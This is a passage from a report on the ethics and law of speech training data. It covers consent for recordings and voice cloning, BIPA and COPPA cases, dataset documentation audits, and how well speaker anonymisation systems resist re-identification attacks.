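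Otter argued that it was only a tool working for the meeting's host. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims but let the main wiretapping and BIPA claims proceed (MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026)). Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter used the conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing models, and could therefore argue that it was a third-party eavesdropper. A company that only transcribed the meeting and deleted the audio would have a much better defence, so training on recordings can create legal risk even if no one has computed a voiceprint.

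Some tools give meeting guests no sign that they are running. A Florida woman sued Granola in July 2026, saying that its note-taking software had captured her online meetings without her knowledge. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) quotes a line from Granola's website that she relies on: "Other people in the room won't know it's there."

Anyone who wants to train on meeting recordings needs agreement from every participant, which is hard to get. If each person in a six-person meeting had an 80% chance of agreeing (an invented figure), independently of the others, all six would agree in only about 26% of meetings, since 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. If the software records each person on a separate track, the builder can drop the tracks of those who refuse, but a colleague's microphone may still have picked up their voices.

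Asking for consent aloud at the start of a meeting is a poor method because participants may say nothing rather than disrupt the session, particularly at work, according to a February 2026 article by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Asking each person privately beforehand, and keeping recording off until everyone has answered, makes it easier to refuse. A note in the file that everyone agreed is not enough, because it can be false. The same article describes a California patient who accuses a medical group of secretly recording consultations with an AI tool and creating false records that patients had "consented". A builder who buys recordings should ask for the consent evidence itself and contact a sample of the speakers.

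### Callers to a company

In August 2026, customers sued Walmart, alleging that its customer service line uses AI to create voiceprints that can identify callers later (Robert, 2026, *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers' voice prints*). Callers hear only that the call and their voice "may be recorded for business purposes, including fraud prevention". Walmart's privacy policy mentions collecting biometric information, but someone calling about a late delivery is unlikely to have read it.

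If Walmart creates voiceprints, the message falls well short of the written release BIPA requires. It would be equally inadequate for obtaining consent to training. "Business purposes" could include almost anything, and a caller may stay on the line only because she wants her parcel.

Sometimes callers don't know which company is listening. SoundHound AI supplies restaurants with a system that takes orders by phone. Saladrigas and colleagues describe a July 2026 suit in which a California customer alleges that SoundHound's servers, not the restaurant, answered and transcribed her calls. If SoundHound wanted to train on such calls, the restaurant could not consent for her, and she would have had no reason to look for SoundHound's terms.

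### What voice actors told researchers

Professional voice actors negotiate over their voices for a living, so they might be expected to have more control over their recordings than anyone else. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 20 voice actors in the United States with four to 20 years' experience. They recruited the actors by email and spoke to each for 40 to 70 minutes about finding work, auditions, contracts, delivering files and AI. Two researchers corrected the transcripts, and the team sorted the material into themes over several rounds.

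At auditions, clients often make actors sign confidentiality agreements but promise little in return about the voice sample. Five of the 20 actors said they had heard their audition recordings in released work. Some treat a request for an unusually long sample as a warning sign. A few had tried putting beeps in their auditions to make them useless to anyone else, but most rejected the idea because it could keep them from getting the job.

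Contracts caused other problems. One actor, the original male voice of a large technology company's assistant, had signed away rights "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He learned from his daughter and a friend that the company was renting out his voice, and he received no further pay when it was used in commercials, explainer videos and a video game. Another actor described a publisher's contract with an attachment, Exhibit A, that allowed voice replication and that the actors never saw. A third had a "No-AI" clause in a video game contract, but the developers had never seen it and synthesised the voice.

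These accounts suggest that the actors' main problem was a lack of information and bargaining power. Many understood the risks well. One drew the same distinction as BIPA, saying that actors had sold their performances but not their voiceprints. But once they delivered a file, they could not tell who had it, and most had no lawyer or union.

The study's interviews are useful evidence of how consent breaks down, but they can't show how often it does. The 20 people who agreed to be interviewed about AI may be more worried about it than their colleagues, and the researchers did not check their accounts against contracts or recordings. The paper's list of 16 incidents repeats some of them and includes a scam that an actor feared but that had not happened.

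### Contracts with voice actors and celebrities

California and Illinois laws make a clause permitting a digital replica unenforceable if three conditions all hold: the clause would let the replica do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, it does not describe the uses in reasonably specific terms, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union when agreeing to it. An actor with a lawyer can therefore still sign a very broad clause.

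Many actors now attach a standard AI rider from the National Association of Voice Actors to their contracts. Any such document is of limited use if the people working with the recordings never see it, as happened with the "No-AI" clause that didn't reach the game's developers. A developer who commissions recordings should store the restrictions with the audio and pass them to every studio and supplier that handles the files. The contract should also cover auditions, ideally by requiring the client to delete the samples of everyone it doesn't hire.

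Clients increasingly use AI for "pick-ups", the small corrections they used to call the actor back to record. An actor may be happy to license a clone of their voice for this if the contract limits it to one production and sets a fee for each use. A general permission to "edit" the recording leaves it unclear whether the client may clone the voice.

Celebrities can get better terms because a developer wants their voices in particular. Meta reportedly paid Judi Dench and others millions, as described earlier, whereas an unknown narrator competes with thousands of others. A celebrity licence covers only the voice that customers hear, and the underlying model may have been trained on recordings of people who never signed a licence.

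Loevy & Loevy make a similar point against Google. Google requires speakers to record a consent statement for its voice-cloning products, but the complaint alleges that it obtained no consent for the hundreds of thousands of hours of speech used to train the underlying models. The contrast shows that Google has a way to obtain consent, but it doesn't prove that the law required Google to ask everyone, because copying one identified person's voice is a different use from learning general patterns of speech.

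### A consent form with separate choices

A speaker might gladly help to improve dictation software and object strongly to a synthetic copy of her voice. The builder of the small corpus could therefore offer every speaker these separate choices, with every box empty at the start:

| Choice | What a "yes" permits | What happens after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Training models that turn speech into text | The builder leaves her clips out of transcription training |
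| Speech generation | Training models that speak in voices not meant to resemble hers | The builder leaves her clips out of generator training |
| Cloning | Uses she selects from the sample wording below | The builder makes no copy of her voice and doesn't train models to imitate it |
| Health or emotion inference | Labelling or predicting the conditions and emotions listed on the form | The builder runs no such analysis |
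| Public release | Letting anyone download her recordings | The recordings stay under restricted access |
| Transfer | Sending recordings to named companies for stated tasks | The builder processes them in-house |
| Duration | Keeping recordings for new models until a date she picks | The builder deletes them when the current project ends |

The form needs a separate line for voiceprints, with the BIPA release and, for European speakers, explicit consent under the GDPR.

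Cloning needs the most careful wording. A developer may use a voice as practice material, training a model to imitate thousands of speakers so that it can later copy anyone. Or the developer may offer customers a synthetic version of one speaker. Many people would accept the first and refuse the second, so the form should ask about each:

> ☐ You may use my recordings to train a model that can copy other people's voices.
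>
> ☐ You may offer customers a synthetic version of my voice, for the uses listed below.
>
> You will pay me the same for this session if I tick neither box.

Some combinations of answers on the consent form conflict in practice. If a speaker allows public release but refuses cloning, the builder can ban cloning in the licence but can't stop someone who downloads the files from cloning her voice anyway, which would take only a few seconds of audio. The builder should explain this beside the form's public-release box. The builder should also explain on the form that deleting her recordings won't remove copies that others have downloaded or change models that have already been trained.

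The builder has to store the answers separately for each speaker. Suppose 1,600 of the 4,000 speakers allow cloning and 2,400 allow public release. The number who allow both could be anything from zero to 1,600, so the builder can't work out from the totals alone how large a public voice-cloning dataset could be.

### Consent in a test of children's speech

*PEDBench* (Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues, 2026) shows how separate permissions work in a real project. It tests whether speech models can detect errors in individual sounds, such as "f" in place of "th", which could help with reading lessons and speech therapy. The team recorded 199 Spanish-English bilingual children aged three to seven naming pictures and saying three set sentences. Two trained annotators transcribed the recordings, and the team kept 334 on which both agreed exactly about the error.

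The consent terms explicitly allowed the team to test other companies' speech recognition models on the children's recordings, but not to publish the recordings. This let the researchers test models from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. They plan to keep the recordings as a private test set, which also has a scientific advantage because developers can't train on the answers. For public release, they substituted 1,188 recordings of adults deliberately mispronouncing words and 1,083 synthetic recordings.

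CMU Kids, an older dataset, has a stricter licence that forbids sending the recordings to third parties, so Shi and colleagues could not test the commercial models on it. A consent form or licence that doesn't anticipate such testing can rule out research that many parents would have supported.

The example also shows how hard it is to define a permission. The team used the children's error patterns to generate 154 synthetic training clips. The clips contain no child's voice, but the children's mistakes helped to train a model. A parent who agreed only to testing might see this as harmless or as a new use. Consent forms can specify whether the builder may make new data based on what it learns from the recordings.

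### Checking that the speaker is the one who signed

A signature shows that somebody agreed, but not that the voice in the recordings is theirs. A dishonest contributor could upload clips from a podcast. Google's voice-cloning products deal with this by having the speaker record a statement that begins "I am the owner of this voice", which the developer can then compare with the other recordings.

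For the small corpus, the check could work like this:

1. Obtain the voiceprint release before computing anything, because the comparison itself creates a speaker embedding.
2. Show the speaker a random sentence and ask her to read it immediately, along with the consent statement. An impostor is unlikely to have a recording of her saying it.
3. Compare this recording with her first session by speaker verification.
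4. Have a person review every mismatch. At a false rejection rate of 1%, software would wrongly reject about 40 of the 4,000 speakers, perhaps because of a cold or a new microphone.
5. Repeat the comparison on later sessions, since someone else may take over the account.
6. Match the name on the release to the payment details. For cloning, add a live video call, because a good voice generator could read the random sentence in step 2.

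Checking whether one person has enrolled under several names is harder. Comparing every pair of 4,000 speakers takes about 8 million comparisons (4,000 × 3,999 / 2), so a false match rate of 0.1% would produce about 8,000 false alarms. Comparing only accounts that share an address, bank account or device makes more sense.

None of this works for the large corpus, which has no signatures to check. If someone writes in claiming to be a podcast guest and offering consent, the builder could test the claim with the same random sentence.

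### Children's voices

Young children can't give valid consent, so a parent or guardian has to decide. BIPA allows a person's "legally authorized representative" to sign the release. In a good study, researchers also ask the child, in words she understands, and stop if she doesn't want to continue.

The main US law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to other services that know they are collecting data from a child of that age. They must obtain verifiable consent from a parent before collecting personal information, which includes a recording of the child's voice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, amended its rules in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The new rules:

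- add voiceprints to the definition of personal information;
- require a parent's separate consent before a service discloses a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the FTC has said that disclosure for training AI is not;
- forbid services to keep children's data indefinitely.

A service may accept a child's voice command without a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to answer the request and then deletes it immediately. A talking toy can respond to a four-year-old's question, but without that consent its maker can't save the recording to improve the next model.

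COPPA covers only data that services collect online from children. It probably doesn't apply to a builder who downloads a podcast in which a father interviews his daughter, or to a researcher who records pupils in a classroom on her own equipment. BIPA and the GDPR don't have this gap. A builder who can't reach the parents should leave children's voices out.

Consent is also a problem in schools because pupils have to use the software the school chooses. In October 2025, Google paid $8.75 million to settle claims that, without notice or consent, it had built voice and face models of Illinois schoolchildren who used Google Workspace for Education. This description comes from Loevy & Loevy, who are suing Google in another case, and the settlement does not establish that the claims were true. Under the FTC's guidance, a school may consent on parents' behalf only when a company uses the data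 for education, so the school's consent would not cover training a commercial speech model.

Permission to use a child's voice should also expire. A parent who signs for a five-year-old makes a choice the child may have to live with as an adult, so the builder should plan to ask her for consent when she turns 18 and delete the recordings if it can't reach her.

### Consent from people who need the money

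Paying people for their voices is fairer than taking recordings for nothing, but people who need the money may find it hard to refuse. Sharma and colleagues found that newer voice actors with few resources tended to accept unclear terms, while more established actors could be more selective. One established actor said his agent asked a client to confirm that it would not use a recording for AI. When the client refused, he and his agent turned the job down.

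An actor without an agent might take a voice recording job to pay the rent. In Illinois, her signature would probably still count as a written release. But it would be weak evidence that she wanted a company to clone her voice, particularly since the clone might compete with her for the next job.

The builder can reduce this pressure by paying the full session fee whichever boxes a speaker ticks on the consent form, and by giving her the form a few days ahead, before she has travelled to a studio or turned down other work. Payment for a clone should be separate and continue for as long as the clone is in use, because a single large bonus would attract the speakers who most need cash that week, and they might regret the decision for years.

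Employees need stronger protection because they can't easily refuse their employer, and European regulators rarely accept their consent as freely given. A call centre that wants to train on its agents' voices should let them refuse without their managers finding out, for example by having an outside firm collect the consent forms. Agents could also negotiate as a group.

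## Documenting a speech dataset so others can check it

A speaker's answers on a consent form protect her only if the people who use her recordings, who may work for another company years later, can find out what she agreed to. Dataset builders can pass this information on in a datasheet, a structured record of how they made a dataset, what it contains and how others may use it. Most published speech datasets come with some documentation, but it usually covers the audio much better than the speakers' consent.

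### From general datasheets to speech

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed documenting each dataset with a datasheet, an idea they borrowed from the electronics industry. Their questions cover why a dataset was made and how it was collected, labelled, distributed and maintained. The questions about recruitment and consent are general enough to suit a collection of photographs as well as speech recordings.

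In *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023) added 28 questions specific to speech after reviewing 178 studies and 220 speech datasets. Builders should state how many hours they collected, including speech they left out, and whether people were reading aloud or talking freely. They should also say how well the transcribers knew the speakers' dialects. Another question is whether speakers who agreed to be recorded also agreed to the release of information about them, such as a disability.

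One of the most useful questions for documentation to answer is whether the builder removed personal details from the audio, the transcript or both. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues found that builders often redact only the transcript. If a builder redacted only the transcript of Maria Keller's message, anyone who played the clip would still hear her name.

Many of the 28 questions concern diversity, because a recogniser trained on a few accents tends to work badly on others. None of them covers speaker embeddings, the version of the consent form or people who happen to be audible in the background. A builder therefore needs some extra fields:

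| Field | What to record | Why it matters more for speech than for text |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker count | The number of people, and whether it is a count or an estimate | Hours of audio don't show how many people's voices are involved |
| Recording setting | Place, equipment and date | The room and microphone can help identify a speaker, and can mislead classifiers |
| Consent | The exact wording and version each speaker agreed to | A form written for transcription may not mention voice cloning |
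| Permitted uses | Each speaker's choices and end date | One recording can train a recogniser or a copy of the speaker |
| Bystanders | Who else is audible, and what the builder did about it | Microphones pick up people who never signed anything |
| Demographic labels | The label, and whether the speaker, a listener or software assigned it | Software can guess sex, age and accent from any clear clip |
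| Derived data | Embeddings, tokens and separated tracks, with deletion dates | These can identify a speaker after the builder deletes the audio |
| Removal | Whom to contact, what the speaker must supply and which copies the builder can reach | Searching for a name won't find an unnamed voice |

The speaker count is hard to fill in because diarisation software usually labels speakers separately in each file, so the host of 100 podcast episodes may appear as 100 different people. To get a true count, the builder would have to compare voices across files, which creates the legal problems described earlier. An estimate is fine if the builder explains how they reached it.

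### What builders document in practice

For *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) approached 32 people who work with voice or similar data and interviewed 13 of them. They also checked the documentation of nine speech datasets (websites, papers and accompanying files) against a list of items in seven categories.

Eight of the nine datasets gave the speakers' gender, but only two gave accents, one gave ages and one gave nationalities. The records of consent were worse. The volunteers who recorded the audiobooks used in LibriSpeech had agreed to make them but not to appear in a dataset. VoxCeleb's speakers had not consented. For TED-LIUM, a collection of recorded talks, Reid and Williams could not tell whether the speakers had consented.

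The interviews help explain why users miss information even when it exists. One interviewee worked with a popular dataset for some time before noticing, by listening, that all the voices were North American, although the accompanying paper had stated this. Another complained that everyone uses their own format. Reid and Williams chose the nine datasets for their variety, so the results show what kinds of gaps occur but not how common they are.

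*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices. It grouped 143 questions about ethics and trustworthiness into categories, and gave a dataset credit for a whole category if its documentation answered any one question in it. The consent category had nine questions, so a dataset that answered only one of them still got full credit for consent.

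Even with this generous scoring, ownership and licensing was the only ethical category that more than half the datasets covered, and naming a licence was enough to count. Datasets that were scraped or derived from other datasets almost never addressed consent or privacy. Very few datasets of any kind had a documented process for removing a record. Datasets of more than 1,000 hours are mostly scraped, so the largest ones tend to have the least documentation of consent. Common Voice is an exception, with more than 30,000 hours from volunteers.

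The audit measured only what dataset builders documented. A builder may have obtained consent without mentioning it, and Hutiri and colleagues stress that a "yes" does not prove that the dataset meets an ethical standard.

*Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 deepfake speech datasets with their papers and project pages. These datasets mix real and synthetic speech so that developers can train software to detect fakes. Only 19 of the 39 had reported counts of male and female speakers, and eight had no licence. The audit did not cover consent.

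Staněk and colleagues traced where the real voices in the datasets came from. Many of the datasets reuse the same few collections, including LJSpeech, which consists of one woman reading books aloud. The researchers could not measure the overlap precisely because dataset builders often did not disclose which speakers or clips they had taken. The overlap can make detectors look better than they are, since the same voices may appear in training and testing. Without that disclosure, a speaker who wanted to withdraw also could not tell from the documentation which datasets contain her voice.

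### Who assigned the labels

In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026), Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues audited gender labels in eight datasets. Six are general speech technology datasets, and researchers made the other two with LGBTQIA+ speakers. Speakers labelled themselves in all eight, but three datasets offered only "male" and "female", two offered a longer fixed list, and three let speakers use their own words.

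The Fairspeech dataset excludes non-binary participants because there were too few for reliable results. Someone who saw only the finished dataset might conclude that none had taken part. A datasheet should therefore record whom the builder excluded and why.

Detailed speaker labels can also identify people. In EdAcc, a collection of accented English, one of the 122 speakers (0.82%) identified outside the usual two gender categories. Anyone who knows that this person took part could use the label to find their recordings. The builder of a similar dataset could keep the label out of the public files and state in the datasheet that it exists.

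Only three of the eight datasets came with a description of an ethics review. Sheppard and colleagues caution that the others may have had one, particularly those from large companies with internal review. An auditor can't tell from the documentation whether a review took place, so the next step is to ask the builder for a record of any approval.

Software often assigns the labels in large collections. *EMILIA2* (2026) describes Emilia2, a 229,000-hour dataset in 41 languages for training speech generators. Its builders used a classifier that identified gender correctly 93.6% of the time on clean read speech. If that accuracy held for all 5.1 million annotated voice records, about 330,000 would have the wrong gender label. Speech from the internet is usually messier, so the real number could be higher.

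The builders describe age and gender as perceived attributes, not facts about the speaker. They also leave emotion blank when the classifier is less than 70% confident, instead of labelling the speaker "neutral". Both are good practice, but another model turns the labels into written descriptions of each voice, and someone who downloads only the descriptions may never see the caveat.

### "Anonymised" recordings and the right to withdraw

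Builders often call recordings anonymised when they have removed the speakers' names but left the voices unchanged. *PROCESS-2* (2026), which describes a dataset for detecting early cognitive impairment, is clearer than most. The dataset contains no direct identifiers, but the paper acknowledges that speech may still carry biometric characteristics. Researchers must therefore state their purpose and accept a data use agreement before downloading the recordings. A datasheet could describe such recordings as "names removed, voices unaltered".

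Removing names can make withdrawal harder. Speakers of the Saarbrücken dialect signed consent forms for the dataset in *Saar-Voice* (2026) and could withdraw at any time. The team linked the recordings only to random speaker numbers, which protects privacy. But if nobody can connect a name to a number, the team can delete a speaker's clips only if she knows her number. The datasheet should include whether speakers receive their numbers.

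Public release also limits withdrawal. *TutlAit v1* (2026) describes Moroccan Tamazight recordings from volunteers who consented through a website's terms and could request deletion at any time, but the builders can delete only the copy they host. A later section covers how to carry out removals.

### How consent terms disappear when datasets merge

Suppose a speaker allows a university to use her recordings for transcription research until 2029, and the university records these conditions properly. Another team merges the recordings with four other collections and publishes the result under a single licence. A third team cuts everything into ten-second clips and keeps only the audio and transcripts. The third team's files have nowhere to store her conditions, so the conditions are lost without anyone deliberately removing them.

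*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traced 95 speech datasets, with 775,000 hours of audio, back to their original sources. Only 26% of the hours had a licence restricting commercial use, but 78% came from at least one source with such a restriction. For 55% of the hours, the dataset's licence was missing or permissive even though a source had restrictions.

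Longpre and colleagues blame dataset builders who repeatedly repackage and relicense data without passing on the documentation. They also found that 69% of the speech came from YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders from crawling it. The audit traced licences and website terms, but not speakers' consent. Records of consent are probably lost even more easily, because dataset repositories have a standard field for the licence and usually none for what each speaker agreed to.

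*CANDOR* (2026) combines 61 speech collections for research on dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by difficulty controlling the muscles. The authors hold consent records for individual participants in only a small subset, and state that they have not independently established that everyone consented. Of the 31 collections that contain dysarthric speech, 19 prohibit redistribution. The authors therefore plan to publish their code, test specifications and a register of the collections instead of the audio.

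This is a responsible way to handle restrictions the authors know about, but an auditor still depends on dozens of hospitals and universities for the consent forms. If a patient withdraws, the original holder has to tell everyone who received a copy.

A licence for a whole collection can also hide gaps in the records about individual speakers. *AegisVox* (2026), a paper on disguising voices in medical conversations, uses a pool of voices called OpenSwara. The pool's web page names an open licence, but the version the researchers used has no consistent record of where each voice came from. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the person who chose the licence had permission from every speaker.

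Sometimes the documentation lacks only a small detail. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines a Kurdish dataset made from two audiobooks. The builders name both the writer and the narrator of one book as having given permission, but only the narrator of the other. Someone may well have had permission to use the second book's text, and one more line in the documentation would show whether they did.

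The safest rule for merging sources is to keep each source's conditions attached to its recordings or, if that isn't possible, to apply the strictest conditions to everything. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) follows this rule for licences. It combines two non-commercial sources with a permissively licensed one, and the whole benchmark is released for non-commercial research.

The same rule works for consent. Suppose a builder merges three invented collections:

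| Collection | Permitted uses | End date |
|---|---|---|
| A | Transcription, speech generation | 2032 |
| B | Transcription | 2029 |
| C | No record | No record |

For the merged dataset, the builder needs the uses that all the collections allow:

permitted uses = uses(A) ∩ uses(B) ∩ uses(C)

The symbol ∩ means "found in both". A and B together allow transcription until 2029. C's terms are missing, so adding it would leave no use that the builder can show everyone permitted. The builder should leave C out until its terms are found. If each clip keeps its own conditions, the builder can still train a speech generator on A.

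### What Emilia2's source links prove

Emilia2 draws on podcasts, livestreams, interviews, public talks and other material from the internet. Its ethics statement treats permission to process a recording, permission to train on it and permission to redistribute material derived from it as separate. It adds that a recording's public availability does not amount to consent or a right to redistribute.

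However, the paper reports no results from this review of its sources. It does not give the number of recordings that passed or failed each test, or explain whose permission counted. The dataset has about 20.5 million audio records, so its builders could hardly have asked every speaker for permission. An auditor would need the decision for each source, the evidence behind it and the date.

The dataset's builders plan to release links to the original recordings, with the annotations and processing settings, once a publisher accepts the paper. They will record when they accessed each source and publish checksums for the lists of links. A checksum is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

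If a dataset links to a podcast interview, an auditor can find out who published the episode, listen to it and read any licence on the page. The guest may be able to find her episode in the list, which she could not do if the dataset contained only numbered clips. If the host deletes the episode, people can no longer download it.

A link to a recording does not show that the guest agreed to anything. It also does not prove what licence the page displayed when the dataset's builders visited, because the host may have changed it later. A saved copy of the licence page would help. A checksum of the list of links shows that the list is unchanged, but the audio behind a link could be different, so an auditor also needs a checksum of each recording.

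Links also don't undo the copying that took place when the builders had to download the recordings to separate the voices and train their models. If the episode disappears from the internet, the builders may still have the guest's voice, but the auditor will have lost the evidence. Keeping a private archive would preserve the evidence, but the guest may want the recording deleted.

The removal plan is more promising. The builders intend to give recordings stable identifiers, so that a removal request applies to later versions and to every copy they host. This matters because the same audio can appear in Emilia2 as short clips, a long monologue and a dialogue. These three forms total 398,000 hours but contain only 229,000 hours of distinct audio. All three refer to one shared file, which makes it easier to find everything that needs deleting.

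The paper gives no total number of speakers. Its test set, already released, pairs every speaker with a reference recording averaging 16 seconds, which is ample for cloning a voice. The test set has only 118 cases, so the builders could realistically document consent for each speaker in it, even if they can't do so for the full dataset.

### Public summaries in the European Union and California

Hutiri and colleagues point out that no global standard specifies what dataset documentation must contain. Two laws now require some AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, but neither requires a full datasheet.

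Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training data with each new general-purpose model. They have until August 2027 to do so for older models. California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 to generative AI systems that were released since 2022 and that Californians can use.

| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models | Generative AI systems |
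| Scraped sources | The web domains that supplied the most data | The sources or owners of datasets, in summary |
| Personal data | Whether the developer used data from its own users | Whether the datasets include personal information |
| Number of speakers | Not required | Not required |
| Wording of speakers' consent | Not required | Not required |

Some speech models fall outside these rules. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model that only transcribes speech as too specialised to be general-purpose, however much computing power went into training it. The California law clearly covers speech generators, but whether it covers transcription models is debatable.

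Even for the models they cover, the summaries contain little of what an auditor needs to know. A list of web domains might include a site that hosts millions of podcast episodes, but a podcast guest couldn't tell from the list whether the developer used her episode. Almost all speech data includes personal information, so stating this adds little. The EU summary is more useful for finding sources, while California's question about personal information at least makes the developer acknowledge that people are in the data.

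The summaries could still help people like the Illinois journalists, who had to infer that companies had trained on their recordings. Confirmation that a developer used a particular site would strengthen that inference. Voluntary disclosure is often poor. In *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), 43 of the 105 table entries list only undisclosed, in-house or web-collected data.

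Yang and colleagues recommend that the standard evaluation of speech generators include disclosure of data sources. This could cover models that the two laws do not, because developers who want to publish comparable results would have to disclose their sources.

### Two sample entries

Here are short entries for the two invented corpora. A real datasheet would have more detail, and the consent choices would be in a separate file with one row per speaker.

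| Field | Small corpus | Large corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 4,000, counted from signed forms | About 500,000, method of estimation not recorded |
| Hours | 2,000 kept out of 2,150 recorded | 500,000 kept, discarded hours not recorded |
| Setting | Speakers' homes, on their own phones | Podcasts and online video, equipment unknown |
| Consent | Form version 1 for the first 600 speakers, version 2 for the rest | None held for most speakers |
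| Permitted uses | Transcription for all, cloning for 1,600, public release for 2,400 | Transcription, relying on legitimate interest in Europe |
| Bystanders | A reviewer listened for other voices and removed those clips | Guests and callers throughout, not counted |
| Labels | Sex, age group and accent, from the speakers | Sex and age group, from software |
| Derived data | One embedding per speaker, for deletion by 1 March 2030 | Embeddings for diarisation, no deletion log |
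| Removal | Speaker number or payment details, by email | Episode and time, through a web form |

The small corpus has a good datasheet, but the auditor should check the two versions of the consent form. If version 1 didn't ask about cloning, none of the first 600 speakers, who signed that version, should be among the 1,600 who allow it. If some are, the auditor should stop the builder from using their recordings for cloning until they have signed version 2. The builder can still use those recordings for transcription in the meantime.

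The large corpus's missing deletion log is a much more serious gap than its unknown equipment, which makes the data less useful but puts nobody's rights at risk. The log matters because the builder computed embeddings of people in Illinois without releases and can't show that those embeddings no longer exist. An auditor should stop all use of the Illinois recordings until the builder has searched for the embeddings and taken legal advice. If the builder can't tell which recordings those are, all use of the corpus has to stop until then.

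More generally, an auditor should stop a planned use if any of these is true:

- the builder has neither consent for that use nor another documented legal basis;
- the recordings came through a merged dataset and nobody can trace the original terms;
- the builder has created embeddings but can't say where they are or when they will be deleted;
- the files contain health labels, with no record of who assigned them or whether the speakers agreed;
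- speakers have no working way to ask for removal.

A complete datasheet can still be wrong, so the auditor should compare it with the underlying records. For the small corpus, the auditor could pick 300 speakers at random and ask for their signed forms. If 1% of speakers had no valid form, the chance that all 300 forms would be in order is about 5%:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Finding no problems in the sample would be good evidence that fewer than about 40 of the 4,000 speakers lack a valid form. Sampling speakers instead of clips prevents a few people with many clips from dominating the sample.

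For the large corpus, the auditor could open the source links for 300 random clips. Some episodes will have disappeared since the builder downloaded them, perhaps because the host closed the podcast or a guest asked to have the interview removed. The auditor usually can't tell which, so the builder should set those recordings aside until someone finds out why.

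## Removing identity before training and honouring withdrawal afterwards

A builder can reduce the harm from a missing consent form or a late withdrawal by disguising the voices before training. Current methods make speakers harder to recognise but do not reliably make them anonymous. Once a model has trained on someone's recordings, the only sure way to remove their influence is to retrain it without those recordings. Even retraining does not stop a speech generator from copying the person's voice.

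### How speaker anonymisation works

Most anonymisation systems follow three steps. With Maria Keller's phone message, they would work like this:

1. Separate the content from the voice. A neural network converts the message into a representation of the words or speech sounds. Many systems also measure pitch, loudness and timing, and compute a speaker embedding.
2. Replace the voice. The system swaps her embedding for another person's, an average of many people's or an artificial one.
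3. Resynthesise. A speech generator combines the content with the new voice.

The result is a stranger's voice saying "It's Maria Keller", so the builder still has to remove her name separately.

One of the standard systems in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* generates an artificial embedding and checks that its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.7. It also multiplies the pitch and energy of each speech sound by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4, to hide the speaker's habits of intonation. *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* (2026) uses an existing multilingual voice-cloning model for the last step, so builders don't necessarily need special software for it.

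*LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that disguises speech with a delay of half a second. Much of the speaker's identity leaks through the first step, which extracts content features that are supposed to hold the words without the voice. A simple classifier given only these features picked the right speaker out of 40 about 29% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

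Anonymisation can also create the data the builder wants to avoid. As with diarisation, a system that computes Maria Keller's embedding to replace it may have made a voiceprint under BIPA, even if it deletes the embedding at once. A system that transcribes her message and generates new speech from the text avoids the problem because it never measures her voice.

### Why the attacker should know the method

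Speaker-recognition software may fail on disguised speech only because it was not trained on any. A builder who publishes a corpus should expect a better-prepared attacker, because the datasheet names the anonymisation method and the code is often public. The attacker can disguise thousands of labelled recordings with the same system and train a recognition network on them. They can then disguise a known recording of the target and use the network to compare it with the clips in the corpus.

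Against an attacker trained on ordinary speech, LiveAnon's equal error rate was 49%, about what guessing would give. It fell to 32% when the attacker trained on disguised speech. The rate was 18% under the rules of the 2026 VoicePrivacy Challenge, where the attacker had also trained on about 9,000 hours of speech converted from one voice to another. The two challenges are not directly comparable, partly because the later one includes pairs of speakers of different sexes, who may be easier to tell apart.

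The best anonymisation systems from the 2024 challenge also did worse against stronger attackers. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) invited teams to attack seven of them in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*. The best attacks cut the EERs by 7 to 18 percentage points, mostly by adapting an existing speaker-recognition network to the disguised speech. The strongest systems still had EERs above 25%, which the organisers call moderate protection.

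In *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues retested four older anonymisation systems for English speech. They measured the equal error rate (EER), which is higher when speakers are harder to identify. The best system had an EER of 21%, down from 34% in 2024. The worst, which only shifts the resonances of the voice, had 4.7%, compared with 3.9% for undisguised speech. A builder who pitch-shifts recordings and calls them anonymous is probably giving the speakers very little protection.

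Even these tests may understate the risk to a corpus, because the attacker in them has to identify each disguised clip separately. If the published files group a speaker's 180 clips under one code, a real attacker can combine the evidence from all of them.

### The US benchmark

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used recordings of 223 native speakers of American English to test five systems built to disguise live speech (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*). The researchers compared disguised clips with original ones using several speaker-recognition networks, and ranked the most similar candidates for each clip.

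They conclude that every system leaked identity. With the weakest, VOXLET, the right person was among the top 50 candidates 45% of the time. Guessing would have succeeded 21% of the time, since 50 candidates are a large share of 223 people. The top candidate was the right person 12% of the time, which is more worrying because it is about 25 times the rate for guessing.

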